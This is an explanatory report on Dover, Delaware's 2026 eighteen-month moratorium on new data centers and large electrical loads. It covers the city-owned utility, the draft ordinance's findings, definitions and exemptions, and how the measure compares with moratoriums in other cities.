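# Dover, Delaware's Moratorium on Data Centers

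## The vote, the city and who regulates data centers in Delaware

On October 12, 2026, the nine-seat city council of Dover, the capital of Delaware, voted to stop considering new data centers for a limited time. The vote was unanimous, according to *In a first for Delaware, Dover passes moratorium on data center development* (Marble, 2026). *Dover council passes data center pause amid concerns* (Myers and Landon, 2026) reported that the measure came up for its final vote as an 18-month pause on new applications, and that city officials were worried about infrastructure and electric rates. An 18-month pause starting on the night of the vote would end in April 2028.

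The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) defines a moratorium as "a temporary pause or suspension of activity." Mattoon, Illinois, passed its moratorium about six weeks before Dover passed one. The version that Dover's council members discussed in August would halt the "acceptance, processing, review, approval and issuance of permits" for new data centers, Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news site, reported that month. During the pause, Dover would study how data centers might affect the city and write permanent policies.

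Some headlines have called the measure a ban, including Hale (2026), *Dover passes temporary data center ban*. The word is fair only with "temporary" in front of it. Councilwoman Donyale Hall, who proposed the pause, told her colleagues in August, "This is not about closing Dover's doors to data centers." That was her aim, but it does not bind the council when it writes permanent rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group that recommends such pauses to local governments, acknowledges in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* that the process may end in a permanent ban, as it did in Groton, Connecticut. It may also end in rules that allow data centers under certain conditions.

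Hale (2026) wrote on September 30 that the council was "moving forward" with the 18-month pause. The article's headline, *Dover passes temporary ban on AI data centers*, was premature, because the final vote came twelve days later.

### A capital with its own electric company

Dover is in Kent County, the middle of Delaware's three counties, and had about 39,000 residents at the 2020 census. Despite its small size, it makes energy policy because it owns its electric company. Most Americans buy power from investor-owned companies, and a state commission approves the rates. Dover's electric company is a city department directed by Paul Waddell, and the city council sets the rates.

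So the people who decide whether a building may go up also decide what everyone pays for electricity. The agenda for September 15, in the City of Dover's *Council Committee of the Whole Meeting* (2026), has both jobs on one evening's list: a change order from the electric department for foundation work, and a little further down, "Proposed Legislation Regarding Data Centers." (The Committee of the Whole is the full council sitting as a committee.)

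Dover's council is responsible for the cost of wires and power supply, which councils elsewhere can leave to a utility and its regulator when they welcome a large power user for the tax revenue. If the city buys equipment or power for a customer who never arrives, its electric ratepayers bear the loss, and they know to blame the council. The city raised residential electric rates in its budget for fiscal year 2027, and the public objected. Councilman David Anderson described the increase as one way to cover a $7 million deficit, according to Delaware Public Media's *Dover committee backs 18-month freeze on data centers* (2026). In arguing for the pause, he said the city had to plan so that ratepayers "aren't stuck with a huge bill for somebody else's work."

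Owning its electric utility also has advantages for Dover, which can earn money from a large, steady customer and set the terms of service itself. Whether a data center would lower or raise other customers' bills depends on those terms and on what the extra power costs the city. This is a large part of what the city wants time to find out.

### What a data center is, and how much a megawatt is

A data center is a building that mainly houses computer servers, which may store files, run websites and business software, mine cryptocurrency or do the computing behind artificial intelligence. Delaware Public Media describes Dover's measure as a pause on "AI data centers," but the August wording that Spotlight Delaware quoted covered new data centers in general. The broader term is easier to apply because one building can do several of these jobs, and its owner can change the mix without altering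 the structure.

AI is nevertheless the main reason that small cities now have to think about data centers. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Answering users afterward takes more chips of the same kind, running day and night. These chips draw far more power than ordinary servers, and nearly all of it turns into heat, so the building needs heavy cooling, which takes more electricity and often water. Data center developers therefore look for land with ample electricity nearby. The Delaware Public Service Commission (2025), the state's utility regulator, observed that such facilities were going up at a speed and scale that utilities and grid operators had not foreseen a few years earlier.

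A data center can look like a warehouse on a site plan but operate quite differently once it opens, which is a problem for planning offices. The preamble to the City of New Castle's *Ordinance 2026 568* (2026), a set of proposed standards from another Delaware city, lists the differences as energy demand, backup power, cooling systems, noise and possible environmental effects. A zoning code that predates the data center boom may have no category for such a building, leaving officials to fit it into one written for storage or light industry.

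Developers and utilities give a data center's size in megawatts (MW), meaning the most power it may draw at once. A megawatt is one million watts. An average American home uses somewhat over 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt of constant use equals the average use of roughly 800 homes.

The commission counts a facility of 25 MW or more as a large load. By the same arithmetic, a constant 25 MW is about what 20,000 homes use. Dover has around 16,000 homes, assuming two and a half people per household, so a single customer at the 25 MW threshold could use more electricity than all the homes in the city combined.

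This rough conversion gives a sense of scale but is not suitable for planning a substation. On a hot afternoon, a house with the air conditioning on draws several times its yearly average, so a megawatt covers far fewer homes when the system is under the most strain. Utilities have to build for that peak. A data center also may not use its full allowance all the time.

The project that made data centers a political subject in Delaware is a 1,200 MW campus proposed for Delaware City, about 35 miles north of Dover. Starwood Digital Ventures, part of the investment firm Starwood Capital Group, and a partner company have applied to build it. The plan has 11 data center structures with 6 million square feet of space, according to WHYY's *Delaware data center proposal continues to face public opposition*, and the campus would be the state's first large-scale data center. The Public Service Commission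 estimated that the campus at full operation would need almost half as much power as the whole state uses. Nobody has publicly proposed anything of that size for Dover. Hall and Waddell said in August that an unnamed developer had made an approach about at least one small-to-medium project.

### City, county, state and regional grid

A data center developer in Delaware needs approvals from several governments, and Dover's moratorium pauses only those the city issues.

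A city decides on land use inside its limits, and the county decides on land outside them, called unincorporated land. Levy Court, Kent County's elected governing body, adopted data center rules in July 2026 that do not apply in Dover or any other incorporated town. Dover's moratorium applies only within the city. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in July that when the county passed its rules, only one vacant parcel in unincorporated Kent County, the site of the former Reichhold Chemical plant north of Dover, had zoning that could allow a data center. An application for that site would go to the county, and Dover's council would have no vote on it.

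New Castle County, to the north, adopted its own zoning rules for data centers in the spring, after months of dispute. WHYY's *‘A modest start’* points out that the rules do not cover projects already in the works. That exception shows why a city might want a moratorium before anyone applies, since rules adopted after an application may come too late to govern it.

The state also has a role. Its environmental department issues permits for emissions such as backup generator exhaust, which are separate from a city's permission to build. The General Assembly, the state legislature, writes utility law, and in June 2026 it passed a group of data center bills, including one that would make developers supply all of a facility's power for the first ten years. Governor Matt Meyer has since signed several measures, including one that denies data centers the state's job creation tax credits, according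 to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation*. When Anderson argued for the pause in August, state officials had not yet written the detailed regulations under the new law, and he wanted to see them before the city committed itself.

The Public Service Commission is also a state body. It approves the rates of Delmarva Power, the investor-owned company that serves much of Delaware, but it does not set Dover's electric rates. The commission has considered a special rate for large users as a way to make data centers pay for the equipment they need. That rate would not by itself protect households on Dover's system, so the city council would have to write its own.

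PJM, which runs the power grid and the wholesale electricity market for Delaware and all or part of a dozen other states, operates above all of these. It does not decide whether Dover gets a data center, but its market sets much of what a city utility pays for power, and demand anywhere in the region can raise those prices. Dover's pause can protect residents from the cost of serving a new data center in the city, but not from price increases caused by data centers in places like Virginia or Pennsylvania.

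### In what sense Dover was first

Marble's headline called the vote "a first for Delaware." Spotlight Delaware had been more careful in August, reporting that Dover appeared to be the first municipality in the state to consider temporarily halting reviews, and would likely be the first jurisdiction of any kind to impose a temporary ban. The claim applies specifically to a temporary stop on applications while a government writes rules. Other Delaware governments had already restricted data centers or turned them away.

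Both counties and a handful of municipalities did so through zoning, which limits where data centers can go and sets conditions on them but still lets developers apply. The City of New Castle also proposed zoning rules. Two small Kent County towns took a harder line. Harrington's council rejected an ordinance that would have allowed data centers (Hale, 2026, *Harrington shoots down ordinance that would allow data centers in city limits*), and by early September Frederica was signaling that it would probably ban them (Hale, 2026, *Frederica Town Council could pass ordinance banning data centers*). Refusing data centers outright goes further than Dover's moratorium, but it doesn't give a town a set period to decide its policy.

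The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 353* (2026) would have stopped all applications and permits for large-scale data centers across the state through January 31, 2027. On June 30, its supporters asked the Senate to suspend the rules and take up the bill immediately, but they lost 6 to 15 and the bill stayed in committee. Passage required a two-thirds vote in each house because the bill would have amended municipal charters, the state laws that give cities their powers. Had it passed, Dover would have been under a pause more than three months before its council voted for one.

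Dover was the first city, county or legislature in Delaware to stop taking data center applications for a set time, but an earlier official pause could also have delayed data centers. In October 2025, the Public Service Commission announced a pause on interconnections, which join new users to the electric system, and argued in the same notice for a special rate for large loads. A developer waiting for a connection might fairly call that a moratorium. But the commission regulates utilities and has no say over zoning or building permits, so cities and counties could still accept applications.

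## The case for a pause: developers' inquiries, limited power and Kent County's new rules

A moratorium stops landowners from applying for something the law might otherwise allow, so a council needs a reason to impose one. The council needs evidence that projects could arrive before the city has rules for them, and that approving one under the old rules could do damage that later rules would not undo. It does not have to prove that data centers are harmful, since the study is meant to determine that. The pause should also last no longer than the work requires. Cities record these reasons as findings, statements of fact and judgment at the head of an ordinance, and a judge who later hears a challenge will probably start with them.

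Dover's findings, lettered A to L, appear in the draft ordinance that Hall brought to the Committee of the Whole on August 11, 2026, in a City of Dover packet. They cover subjects ranging from wastewater to police coordination, and most could apply to any American city worried about data centers. The findings specific to Dover are that the city has little electricity to spare, developers are already asking for it, other industries need it more, and Kent County's new rules will send more developers to the city.

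### What the electric department advised

According to the draft, the Electric Department "has advised City officials that available electrical capacity is limited." One or more large customers could affect the system's reliability and reserves, electric rates and the city's long-term power purchases. They could also use up power that Dover wants for new homes, shops and factories. Waddell and Hall presented the item together. Both told the committee that the city needed a fuller study of its electrical infrastructure and other utilities before it wrote a permanent policy, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported.

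"Capacity" can mean the size of the substations and lines inside the city, the transmission that brings in outside power, or the amount of generation the city has under contract. A city short of contracted power can buy more at the market price, while a new substation can take years. One finding in the draft describes capacity as "finite," which is true of every utility. The draft mentions power purchases, transmission improvements and substation upgrades as possible costs, but it does not identify which of them Dover would need.

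The most serious claim in the draft is that "cumulative proposed electrical demands substantially exceed presently available planning reserves." A planning reserve is the margin a utility keeps above expected demand to cover growth and breakdowns. If the claim is right, Dover could not have served everyone asking for power without adding to its system or its supply, which alone would be a good reason to stop and plan. But the draft gives neither the total demand nor the size of the reserve. It also makes a milder claim in a later finding, that pending proposals "could" significantly affect the reserves, which is quite a different problem from exceeding them.

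The engineering case the public saw in August rested mostly on Waddell's professional judgment. That judgment deserves some weight, because his department runs the system and a utility director often has reason to welcome a large, steady customer. Still, the city could have published a page of figures on its spare capacity without naming any developer, which would have made the finding much stronger.

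### Who had asked to build

Officials gave differing accounts of developers' interest. Hall and Waddell spoke of at least one small-to-medium project but refused to add details when pressed. Anderson told Delaware Public Media that at least two entities had asked city officials about building data centers, and that he was not at liberty to name them. The draft refers to "pending large-load projects" that may need about 35 MW or more.

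These accounts can all be true, since "at least one" project could mean two, and two companies may have been asking about the same project. Even 35 MW is small to medium by the industry's standards, about 3 percent of the demand of the campus proposed for Delaware City, but it is very large for Dover. A constant 35 MW would supply about 28,000 average homes, far more than the city has.

The 35 MW figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the draft could mean that each project might need that much or that all of them together might. The figure also concerns "large-load projects," and the draft's definition of a large electrical load facility covers any facility requesting more than 5 MW of new service, whatever it makes, so a factory could account for some of the total. The draft therefore doesn't show that a developer had proposed a 35 MW data center in Dover.

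"Pending" is also a strong word, because a pending project in a planning office normally has an application on file, and neither the draft nor the officials' remarks in August identified one. Finding L refers to inquiries that "have already been received or are anticipated," which would be true even if no developer had inquired yet. Inquiries take little effort, and a developer may ask several utilities about the same project but build in only one place, so a count of inquiries tends to overstate how many projects will be built.

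Inquiries with few details can still be a good reason for a pause, because a council that waits for a complete application may be too late to apply new rules to it. But Dover can fairly be criticized for sharing less evidence than it could have. Developers often want confidentiality while they negotiate for land, which may explain the missing names, but not why the city gave no dates for the inquiries and no definite project sizes.

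The public had more information in Seattle, which, like Dover, owns its electric utility. The Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* cites April reports that four companies had approached Seattle City Light about five large data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW. Seattle residents could compare that figure with the utility's size to judge whether a pause was reasonable, while Dover's residents had to trust the officials who had taken the developers' calls.

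### Did the county's rules push developers toward Dover?

Hall argued that Kent County's rules made the matter urgent. On July 21, three weeks before the committee met, Levy Court had adopted buffers, noise limits and other conditions for data centers on unincorporated land. Hall warned in her written statement that this might speed up proposals inside municipal boundaries, and the draft includes the same argument as a finding. The reasoning is that a developer who dislikes the county's conditions will look for land in the city, which has no such conditions.

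That could happen only if developers had first wanted to build on county land, and there is little sign that they did. The former Reichhold Chemical plant was the only vacant parcel with suitable zoning, though the county had also identified a site south of Felton that it could rezone. Sarah Kiefer, the county's planning director, told Spotlight Delaware in July that nobody had approached the county with a data center application. WBOC's *Kent County approves new data center rules* (2026) likewise reported no active applications for unincorporated land.

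Linda Parkowski runs the Kent Economic Partnership, a development group that helped draft the county's ordinance, according to Delaware Public Media's *Kent County Levy Court passes new ordinance to place restrictions* (2026). She testified at the July meeting that no data center developers were calling her office about Kent County, and that such calls were unlikely. "It will end up in a municipality," she said of any project. Her forecast supports Hall's conclusion but not the explanation Hall gave for it, because towns tend to have the electric service, water and sewers that a data center needs and would attract developers even without the county's ordinance.

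The county's rules also help developers by allowing data centers "by right" in two industrial districts, so a project that meets every requirement could go ahead without a public hearing before Levy Court. A developer might well prefer that to a city with annoyed voters and a council that has no settled policy. Commissioner Jody Sweeney told WBOC that he wanted to end by-right approval, and county lawyers were studying whether a moratorium or a complete ban would be legal. A county ban would strengthen Hall's argument, though with only two candidate sites there would be little development to displace.

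Harrington, a small city in the same county, provides better evidence. A possible data center at the former Burris Logistics building, inside Harrington's limits, was already under consideration when Levy Court voted, so the county's new rules could not have pushed it there. Harrington's council rejected data centers about a week after Dover's committee met, despite a $1 million offer, according to a Spotlight Delaware headline.

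At least one developer wanted to build in a Kent County municipality and was willing to pay to do so, and after August that developer had reason to look elsewhere. With Harrington refusing and Frederica leaning toward a ban, Dover could argue more plausibly in October than in August that restrictions elsewhere would push developers toward it, though the pressure would come more from neighboring towns than from the county. However, no public account connects the Harrington developer with Dover. The dates of Dover's inquiries would help settle the matter, because the county's rules cannot have caused any inquiry made before the county began considering them in June. A pause in Dover may likewise send developers on to Smyrna or Milford.

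### Hydrogen and the other claims on Dover's power

Dover had planned other uses for its electricity. The draft lists clean hydrogen production first, followed by aviation maintenance, logistics and cargo, manufacturing and housing. Hall warned in a statement that large data centers could displace industries that employ more people.

The hydrogen project was the most immediate. A Wilmington-based company had recently announced plans for a production plant in Dover, and the council was already changing its zoning code to deal with the industry. The City of Dover's *Regular City Council Meeting* (2026) lists a July 13 public hearing and final reading for Ordinance 2026-10, which had its first reading on May 11. The ordinance would amend the rules on clean hydrogen in the city's manufacturing zone and three industrial park zones, including one for aviation. The council took up these changes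 and a halt to data centers within a few months of each other.

"Clean hydrogen" is hydrogen made with low greenhouse gas emissions. It is commonly made by electrolysis, which splits water with an electric current and uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. A plant drawing 5 MW around the clock would make a little over two metric tons a day. The plant planned for Dover is another potential large user of the city's electricity and water, according to Rush, in *Dover Considers 18-Month Moratorium on Data Centers*.

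Council President Fred Neil called electricity costs and data centers a complicated "jigsaw puzzle" and told the committee that the city would need more time to solve it, especially after the hydrogen announcement. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If both projects draw on the same substations and power contracts, promising power to one reduces what the city can offer the other. A council that takes applications in order of arrival would then give the power to whoever files first.

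The August draft's halt applied to any new facility requesting more than 5 MW, and its exemptions did not include hydrogen. If the hydrogen plant needed more than that, the ordinance could have stopped the project that its findings list first among the reasons for saving power. Hall said in August that she would work on the wording with city staff before introducing a final version.

The draft also lacks the numbers to support the jobs argument. Data centers employ few people for the power they use, and an aircraft maintenance hangar would almost certainly employ more per megawatt. It is much less clear that a hydrogen plant would, because electrolysis is also highly automated. The draft leaves the comparison to the study, which would cover permanent and construction jobs, tax revenue and "competing industrial uses." Until the study is done, the council has good reason to keep its options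 open but not to rank one industry above another.

### The rate rise and the $7 million deficit

Hall's proposal reached the committee when Dover residents were already angry about their electric bills. The council had approved new electric rates on June 8, and in July staff asked it to approve a corrected version because the first contained an error. That month, Neil reported answering many emails from constituents about the increases and encouraging people to use a free energy efficiency program, according to minutes in the City of Dover's *Regular City Council Meeting* (2026). Belinda Main, a Reese Street resident, brought up rising utility rates at the open forum before the July 27 meeting.

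Anderson had tied the increase to the budget deficit, not to any data center, so none of this shows that a data center would raise rates in Dover. But the increase made a second one politically dangerous, because residents who had just paid more to help balance the city's budget were unlikely to accept another rise to pay for a substation that served a private company.

Supporters of data centers argue that they could bring revenue and economic activity to a city that has struggled to balance its budget, Rush reported. That argument is weaker in Delaware than in some other states because Delaware has no sales tax and does not tax business equipment as property. The servers, which make up much of a data center's value, would add little or nothing to the city's tax base. Dover could tax the land and the building, but much of its gain would have to come from selling electricity at a profit,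 so the revenue argument depends on the same unknowns as the argument for a pause.

### Supporters and doubters

The committee discussed the proposal in August, near the end of a four-hour meeting, after arguments over building codes and opioid settlement money. It voted unanimously to move the proposal forward. Spotlight Delaware called it a rare moment of unity between the city government and the public, and the residents who had stayed that late said they supported the pause.

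Hall wanted the city to make an "informed decision" about whether data centers suit Dover, and to find out how to accept them without passing the cost to residents. Spotlight Delaware reported that Anderson asked his social media followers on July 30, before the meeting, whether Dover should have a moratorium. Most replies were favorable, though some people wanted an outright ban.

Anderson based his case more on timing than on the inquiries. He pointed to state regulations that had not yet been written and to changes in technology, and he particularly wanted to see the effect of House Bill 445, which would require large energy users to produce their own power in some way. This is a good reason to wait, because a data center that had to produce its own power would take much less of Dover's supply, although it might still need the city's lines and a backup connection.

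Bill Faust, a resident who often criticizes the city government, also backed the pause. He wanted the city to avoid creating "another monster" by overloading its electricity and water systems. At the county's July meeting, State Senator Eric Buckson, a Republican from Dover who had introduced the failed statewide moratorium, accepted that data centers were necessary but said that nobody fully understood their local effects. He went further than Hall and suggested that the county ban them.

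Parkowski raised the main objection, which was to the length of the pause. She urged the city to settle its policy in less than 18 months, because businesses might read the measure as a sign "that we're not open for business." The August draft made her worry more reasonable, since it would have blocked a manufacturer needing 6 MW as well as data centers. The draft also has no timetable to show why the study needs a year and a half. Kent County, by comparison, introduced its ordinance at a workshop in June and adopted it in July.

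That comparison is a little unfair to Dover, because the county does not run an electric company and had no power system to study. Dover can borrow zoning standards for noise and buffers from other places, but rates and supply contracts for a large customer have to fit its own system. If the council took Parkowski's advice, it could finish the zoning rules early and keep only the electrical questions open, or repeal the pause once both were done, which the draft would allow.

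No developer, landowner or construction union appears in the published account of the August debate. The companies behind the inquiries could have confirmed or corrected the 35 MW figure, but the public still did not know who they were when the committee endorsed the pause. Nobody spoke outright in favor of data centers at Kent County's July meeting. In New Castle County, by contrast, building trades unions had fought consumer advocates and environmental groups over data center rules for months, and the unions' interest in construction jobs gave the county council a reason to hesitate.

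## Drafting the pause: what it covers, what it exempts and how long it lasts

The draft ordinance in the City of Dover's August 11 packet gives the council's reasons in its findings, followed by nine numbered sections that determine which projects have to wait. The detailed clauses come only from that draft, and the council may have changed any of them before it voted on October 12.

It had time to do so. In August the committee recommended only that staff work with council members to prepare an ordinance, according to the City of Dover's September 14 agenda. Elected bodies also rewrite these measures at the last minute. The Dubuque County supervisors had a four-month draft but passed a 12-month moratorium, according to KDST's *Dubuque County Supervisors Approve Moratorium on Data Center Development*.

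The pause apparently stayed at 18 months from August to October, but what it covers is less clear. Marble described the measure as a moratorium on building data centers, Myers and Landon as one on new data center applications, and Hale as one on AI data centers. None of them mentioned the "other large electrical load facilities" in the title of the August draft. The council may have dropped these facilities, or the reporters may have left them out for brevity, so it is unclear whether the pause would apply to, for example, a hydrogen company considering Dover.

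### Two kinds of facility

The draft applies to new data centers and large electrical load facilities, which it defines differently. A data center is a facility "primarily engaged in housing computer servers" or equipment for cloud computing, AI, cryptocurrency and similar work. The definition depends on the building's main use and has no minimum size. An insurance company's office with a server room would not count, but a separate building for its backup servers would, even if it drew no more power than a supermarket.

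The draft defines a large electrical load facility as anything that asks for more than 5 MW of new electrical service, through one connection or several combined, "or any threshold established by the City Electric Department." Because "or" joins the tests, a facility has to meet only one of them. Waddell's department could therefore widen the pause without a council vote, for example by setting a 2 MW threshold that stops a small factory. Oddly, it could not narrow the pause to let a hydrogen plant through, because any facility asking for more than 5 MW would still exceed the limit written into the ordinance.

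Covering every large user is reasonable because a substation carries the same load whether the customer runs servers or furnaces, and Dover was mainly worried about electricity. The broad wording also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the pause by calling a project something else. But the city wants to save power for certain industries, and the draft has no clause giving them priority over data centers.

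The pause probably won't affect new housing. Bay Village, a recent Dover project in the same packet, has 250 units, which would need 1.25 MW if each drew 5 kilowatts at the busiest hour. Logistics companies are more likely to be affected, because fifteen 350-kilowatt truck chargers running at once would draw 5.25 MW.

The 5 MW test also depends on how much power a customer requests from the city, not how much it uses. A factory that needed 12 MW but generated 8 MW on site could request 4 MW and stay outside the definition, as long as it did not want backup power from the city. A data center with the same arrangement would still have to wait, although state lawmakers want data centers to supply their own power.

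### What the city would stop doing

Section 3 of the draft lists twelve things the city "shall not" do for these facilities. Five are general: accept, process, review, approve and issue permits. The other seven are specific approvals a project may need between buying land and opening: rezonings, subdivisions, conditional uses (which the zoning code allows only with special permission), site plans, building permits, utility service agreements and certificates of occupancy.

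Pausing fewer types of approval would leave gaps. If the city stopped only building permits, a developer could spend the 18 months getting land rezoned and a site plan approved, then be among the first to seek a building permit when the pause ended, perhaps with a legal claim to build under the old rules.

Of the items on the list, utility service agreements depend most on Dover owning its electric company. A signed agreement could commit the city to new equipment or years of power purchases before anyone had applied to build, so this may be the most useful item for a council worried about electric bills.

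Including certificates of occupancy in the pause is harder to justify. A city issues one when a building is finished and safe to use, so withholding it hurts an owner who has already paid for construction. City of Middleburg Heights' *An ordinance establishing a moratorium on accepting for filing and consideration* (2026), a proposal introduced in Ohio in June, would also halt occupancy permits for data centers. Nobody has publicly identified a data center under construction in Dover, so withholding certificates would do little to stop the projects that worried the council. But it could badly hurt the owner of a new 6 MW factory that was half built when the pause began, who could finish the building and then be unable to open it until 2028.

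The draft is less thorough about existing buildings. A warehouse converted into a data center would presumably count as a "new" one, but the draft doesn't state this, while the Middleburg Heights proposal covers any "change of use." City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) bars owners from converting a warehouse or other large industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet into a data center. Dover's draft also doesn't mention additions to an existing data center. Aurora's moratorium applies to expansions as well as new applications, according to The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium*.

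### Applications already on file

Under Section 4, the city would stay any application that was complete before the pause took effect, unless the applicant withdrew it. The city would keep a stayed application on file but stop working on it. The draft does not specify whether the city would later judge the project by the old rules or the new ones. It also has no provision for applications that were filed but incomplete, though those would presumably stop too, since Section 3 forbids the city to process anything.

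Other cities adopted less strict moratoriums. Aurora exempted projects whose completed petitions had arrived before the effective date. Fahey (2026) reported in *Data center pause highlights growth debate* that Charlotte's moratorium does not apply to projects already approved.

Under Dover's approach, developers gain nothing by rushing to apply between the first public discussion and the final vote, which were two months apart. The drawback is that it treats a developer who has followed the existing rules and paid for engineering drawings the same as one who has only made a phone call. Whether Delaware law allows that is a separate question.

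Under the draft, the city manager may recommend "limited exemptions" where the pause might lead to a vested-right claim (a developer's claim to finish under the old rules) or a takings claim (an owner's demand for payment because a rule has burdened the property too heavily). The council then decides whether to grant them. This would help an owner with a plausible lawsuit, but the city could not exempt a project merely because it liked it.

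### Who is exempt, and how five projects would fare

Section 5 exempts government facilities, hospitals, universities, public safety facilities, existing telecommunications facilities, infrastructure owned by public utilities, and routine maintenance. It also exempts existing industrial users whose electrical demand grows by less than 20 percent. Five hypothetical projects show how the definitions and exemptions work together.

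| Project | Definition it meets | Exemption | Result under the August draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 MW server building | Data center | None | Stopped |
| 35 MW data center | Both | None | Stopped |
| 10 MW hydrogen plant | Large electrical load facility | None | Stopped |
| University computing center | Data center; also large load if over 5 MW | Universities | Allowed |
| Factory raising its demand by 15% | Usually neither | Industrial growth under 20% | Allowed |

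There is some reason to stop the 3 MW server building, because if it ran constantly it would use as much electricity as about 2,400 average homes, or 15 percent of the homes in Dover. But a 3 MW factory next door would use just as much and could go ahead. Treating them differently makes sense only if data centers cause problems besides their electricity use, such as generator exhaust, which is among the subjects the city plans to study.

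The 35 MW data center meets both definitions, so it would have to wait even if the council had removed all other large users from the final text. Dividing it into seven 5 MW buildings would not exempt it, because each would still be a data center.

The city could not sign a service agreement for the full hydrogen plant until the pause ended, but the company could build half of it, since the limit applies only above 5 MW. Once open, the smaller plant might count as an existing industrial user and grow by just under 20 percent at a time. The draft does not limit the number of expansions, so four rounds of 19 percent would take the plant from 5 MW to slightly more than 10 MW. A company would be unlikely to build a plant that way, but the possibility shows that the exemption is poorly matched to the rest of the draft. It would be simpler to exempt the industries the council wants, or to let the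 council approve individual large users by a vote.

The draft exempts university computing centers of any size, so at Delaware State University in Dover, a 30 MW research cluster would be treated the same as a 1 MW one. It also leaves open whether the university must own the building, run it or only provide the land. A private company leasing part of the campus could therefore try to claim the exemption. The exemption for "government facilities" has the same weakness, which matters in a state capital. Aurora's wording is narrower, exempting public safety or emergency facilities "operated by government entities." Dover could have required that an exempt institution own the computers and use them mainly for its own work.

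The factory would seldom need its exemption. If it used 4 MW, a 15 percent increase would add 0.6 MW, far below 5 MW of new service. The increase alone would exceed 5 MW only if the factory already used more than 33 MW.

The exemption matters more if the city counts a customer's old and new connections together, which is one reading of the draft's "cumulative electrical demand." On that reading, a factory using 4.5 MW that added 15 percent through a second connection would reach about 5.2 MW, and the exemption would let it proceed. If it added 25 percent, it would reach about 5.6 MW and have to wait, even though it had asked for little more than 1 MW and a new factory asking for 4.9 MW could go ahead. The council could prevent this by stating that existing demand does not count.

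### Where other places drew the line

Many of the moratoriums from 2026 cover only data centers above a certain size. The threshold is 10 MW in Savannah and Baltimore and 25 MW in Montgomery County, Maryland. A bill that Maine's legislature passed in April would have barred state agencies and municipalities from approving data centers of 20 MW or more, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026).

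Seattle's threshold is 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). This unit measures the total electrical flow that transformers and cables must carry, including a part that does no useful work. For a large data center, 20 MVA would be about 19 MW.

None of the higher figures would suit Dover. A constant 19 MW is the average use of about 15,000 homes, nearly as many as the city has. Even Savannah's 10 MW threshold would allow a data center that used as much power as half of those homes. Governor Meyer and Jameson Tweedie, Delaware's public advocate, asked the Public Service Commission to require data centers larger than 25 MW to pay their fair share to connect, according to Delaware News. That threshold may work for a connection charge on a much larger electric system, but in Dover it would exclude almost everything the council was worried about.

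Dover could have adopted Savannah's way of measuring electrical load without adopting its threshold. Savannah's ordinance counts a data center's "aggregate designed electrical load capacity," so a developer cannot stay under the limit by requesting a small connection now and a larger one later. Dover's draft avoids this problem for data centers by setting no minimum for them, but other large users could still do this because their 5 MW test depends on what they request.

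Some cities set the threshold by floor area instead. Mattoon chose 21,780 square feet, and Urbana, Ohio, chose 10,000, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City council approves moratorium to suspend progress on data center project*. Planners can check floor area on a site plan without an electrical engineer, but it is a rough guide to power use. The campus proposed for Delaware City would need 1,200 MW for 6 million square feet, or 200 watts per square foot. At that rate, Mattoon's threshold corresponds to about 4.4 MW and Urbana's to 2 MW. But equipment can be packed much more tightly, and a 320-square-foot shipping container of cryptocurrency machines can draw 1 MW or more.

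The 3 MW server building would cover about 15,000 square feet at the Delaware City density. That is small enough for a developer to apply to build it in Mattoon, Savannah or Seattle, but not in Urbana or under Dover's draft.

Cleveland limited its pause to new "standalone, principal-use" data centers (City of Cleveland, *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers*, 2026), which is close to Dover's "primarily engaged" test. A proposed City of Little Rock ordinance concerns "hyperscale" facilities, the industry's term for the largest data centers. On its own, that term would poorly suit a city worried about 35 MW.

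Rochester, New Hampshire, has proposed a permanent definition of a data center that is more detailed than the one in Dover's draft. According to the City of Rochester's *City Council holds public hearing to discuss data centers in Rochester* (2026), it covers a building, a campus "or any portion thereof," together with its cooling, backup generators and energy storage. Dover's draft mentions only the facility that houses the computers, so a developer might argue that a generator yard on the same land is a separate project and apply for it during the pause.

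Dover's draft sets no minimum size for data centers. This is an advantage over the other approaches, because any threshold would partly prejudge the study, which is supposed to find out how large a data center the city can serve. But the draft is broader than it needs to be, since exempting server buildings under half a megawatt would have spared local businesses at little risk to the power system.

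### What the city has to study

Section 6 directs the city to prepare recommendations under seven headings: electrical capacity, ratepayer protection, infrastructure, land use, environmental standards, economic impact and technology. The ratepayer heading is the most specific and includes power purchase agreements, charges based on a customer's highest demand, and recovery of stranded costs, meaning money the city spends on a customer who then leaves or never uses the equipment.

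An opening clause of the draft names public safety, cybersecurity, and state and federal regulation among the matters that need more study, but the list in Section 6 includes none of them. The omission of state regulation is the strangest, because waiting for the state's regulations was one of Anderson's main reasons for supporting a pause. The city could still study these subjects, but the ordinance would not require it to.

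The draft also names no department or consultant to lead the work and sets no budget, date for an interim report or deadline for the recommendations. Maine's bill would have created a council of officials, energy experts and other stakeholders to develop guidelines. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that Prince George's County, Maryland, already had a data center task force, whose work led to the county's moratorium. Dover's Electric Department could probably do much of the electrical part of the work, but it would have to do so while running the system.

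Section 7 requires the city to "consider" permanent regulations before the pause ends. The council could meet that requirement by debating an ordinance and voting it down. Unless the council then extended the pause, data center developers would return to the zoning code it had found inadequate.

### Eighteen months, or longer

The draft would take effect immediately on adoption and last 18 months. If the adopted ordinance kept that wording, the pause runs from October 12, 2026 to April 12, 2028. Dover's council usually meets on the second and fourth Mondays, so its last regular meeting before the pause ends would be on April 10, 2028.

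The August packet also contains a timetable for an ordinary zoning change, a revision of the rules on recreation space that developers must provide with new housing. Council members would review a framework on August 11, staff would write the text in the fall, the Planning Commission would hold a hearing in December, and the council would vote on January 11, 2027, five months after reviewing the framework. If data center rules took as long, the city would need a framework by about November 2027, which leaves 13 months for the study.

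Thirteen months is generous for writing noise limits and setbacks, since other governments have already written theirs. It is more reasonable for an electrical study, especially if the city has to hire a consultant and wait for the state. The council could have set an earlier deadline for the zoning work within the 18 months, which would also have addressed some of Parkowski's concern about the signal to businesses.

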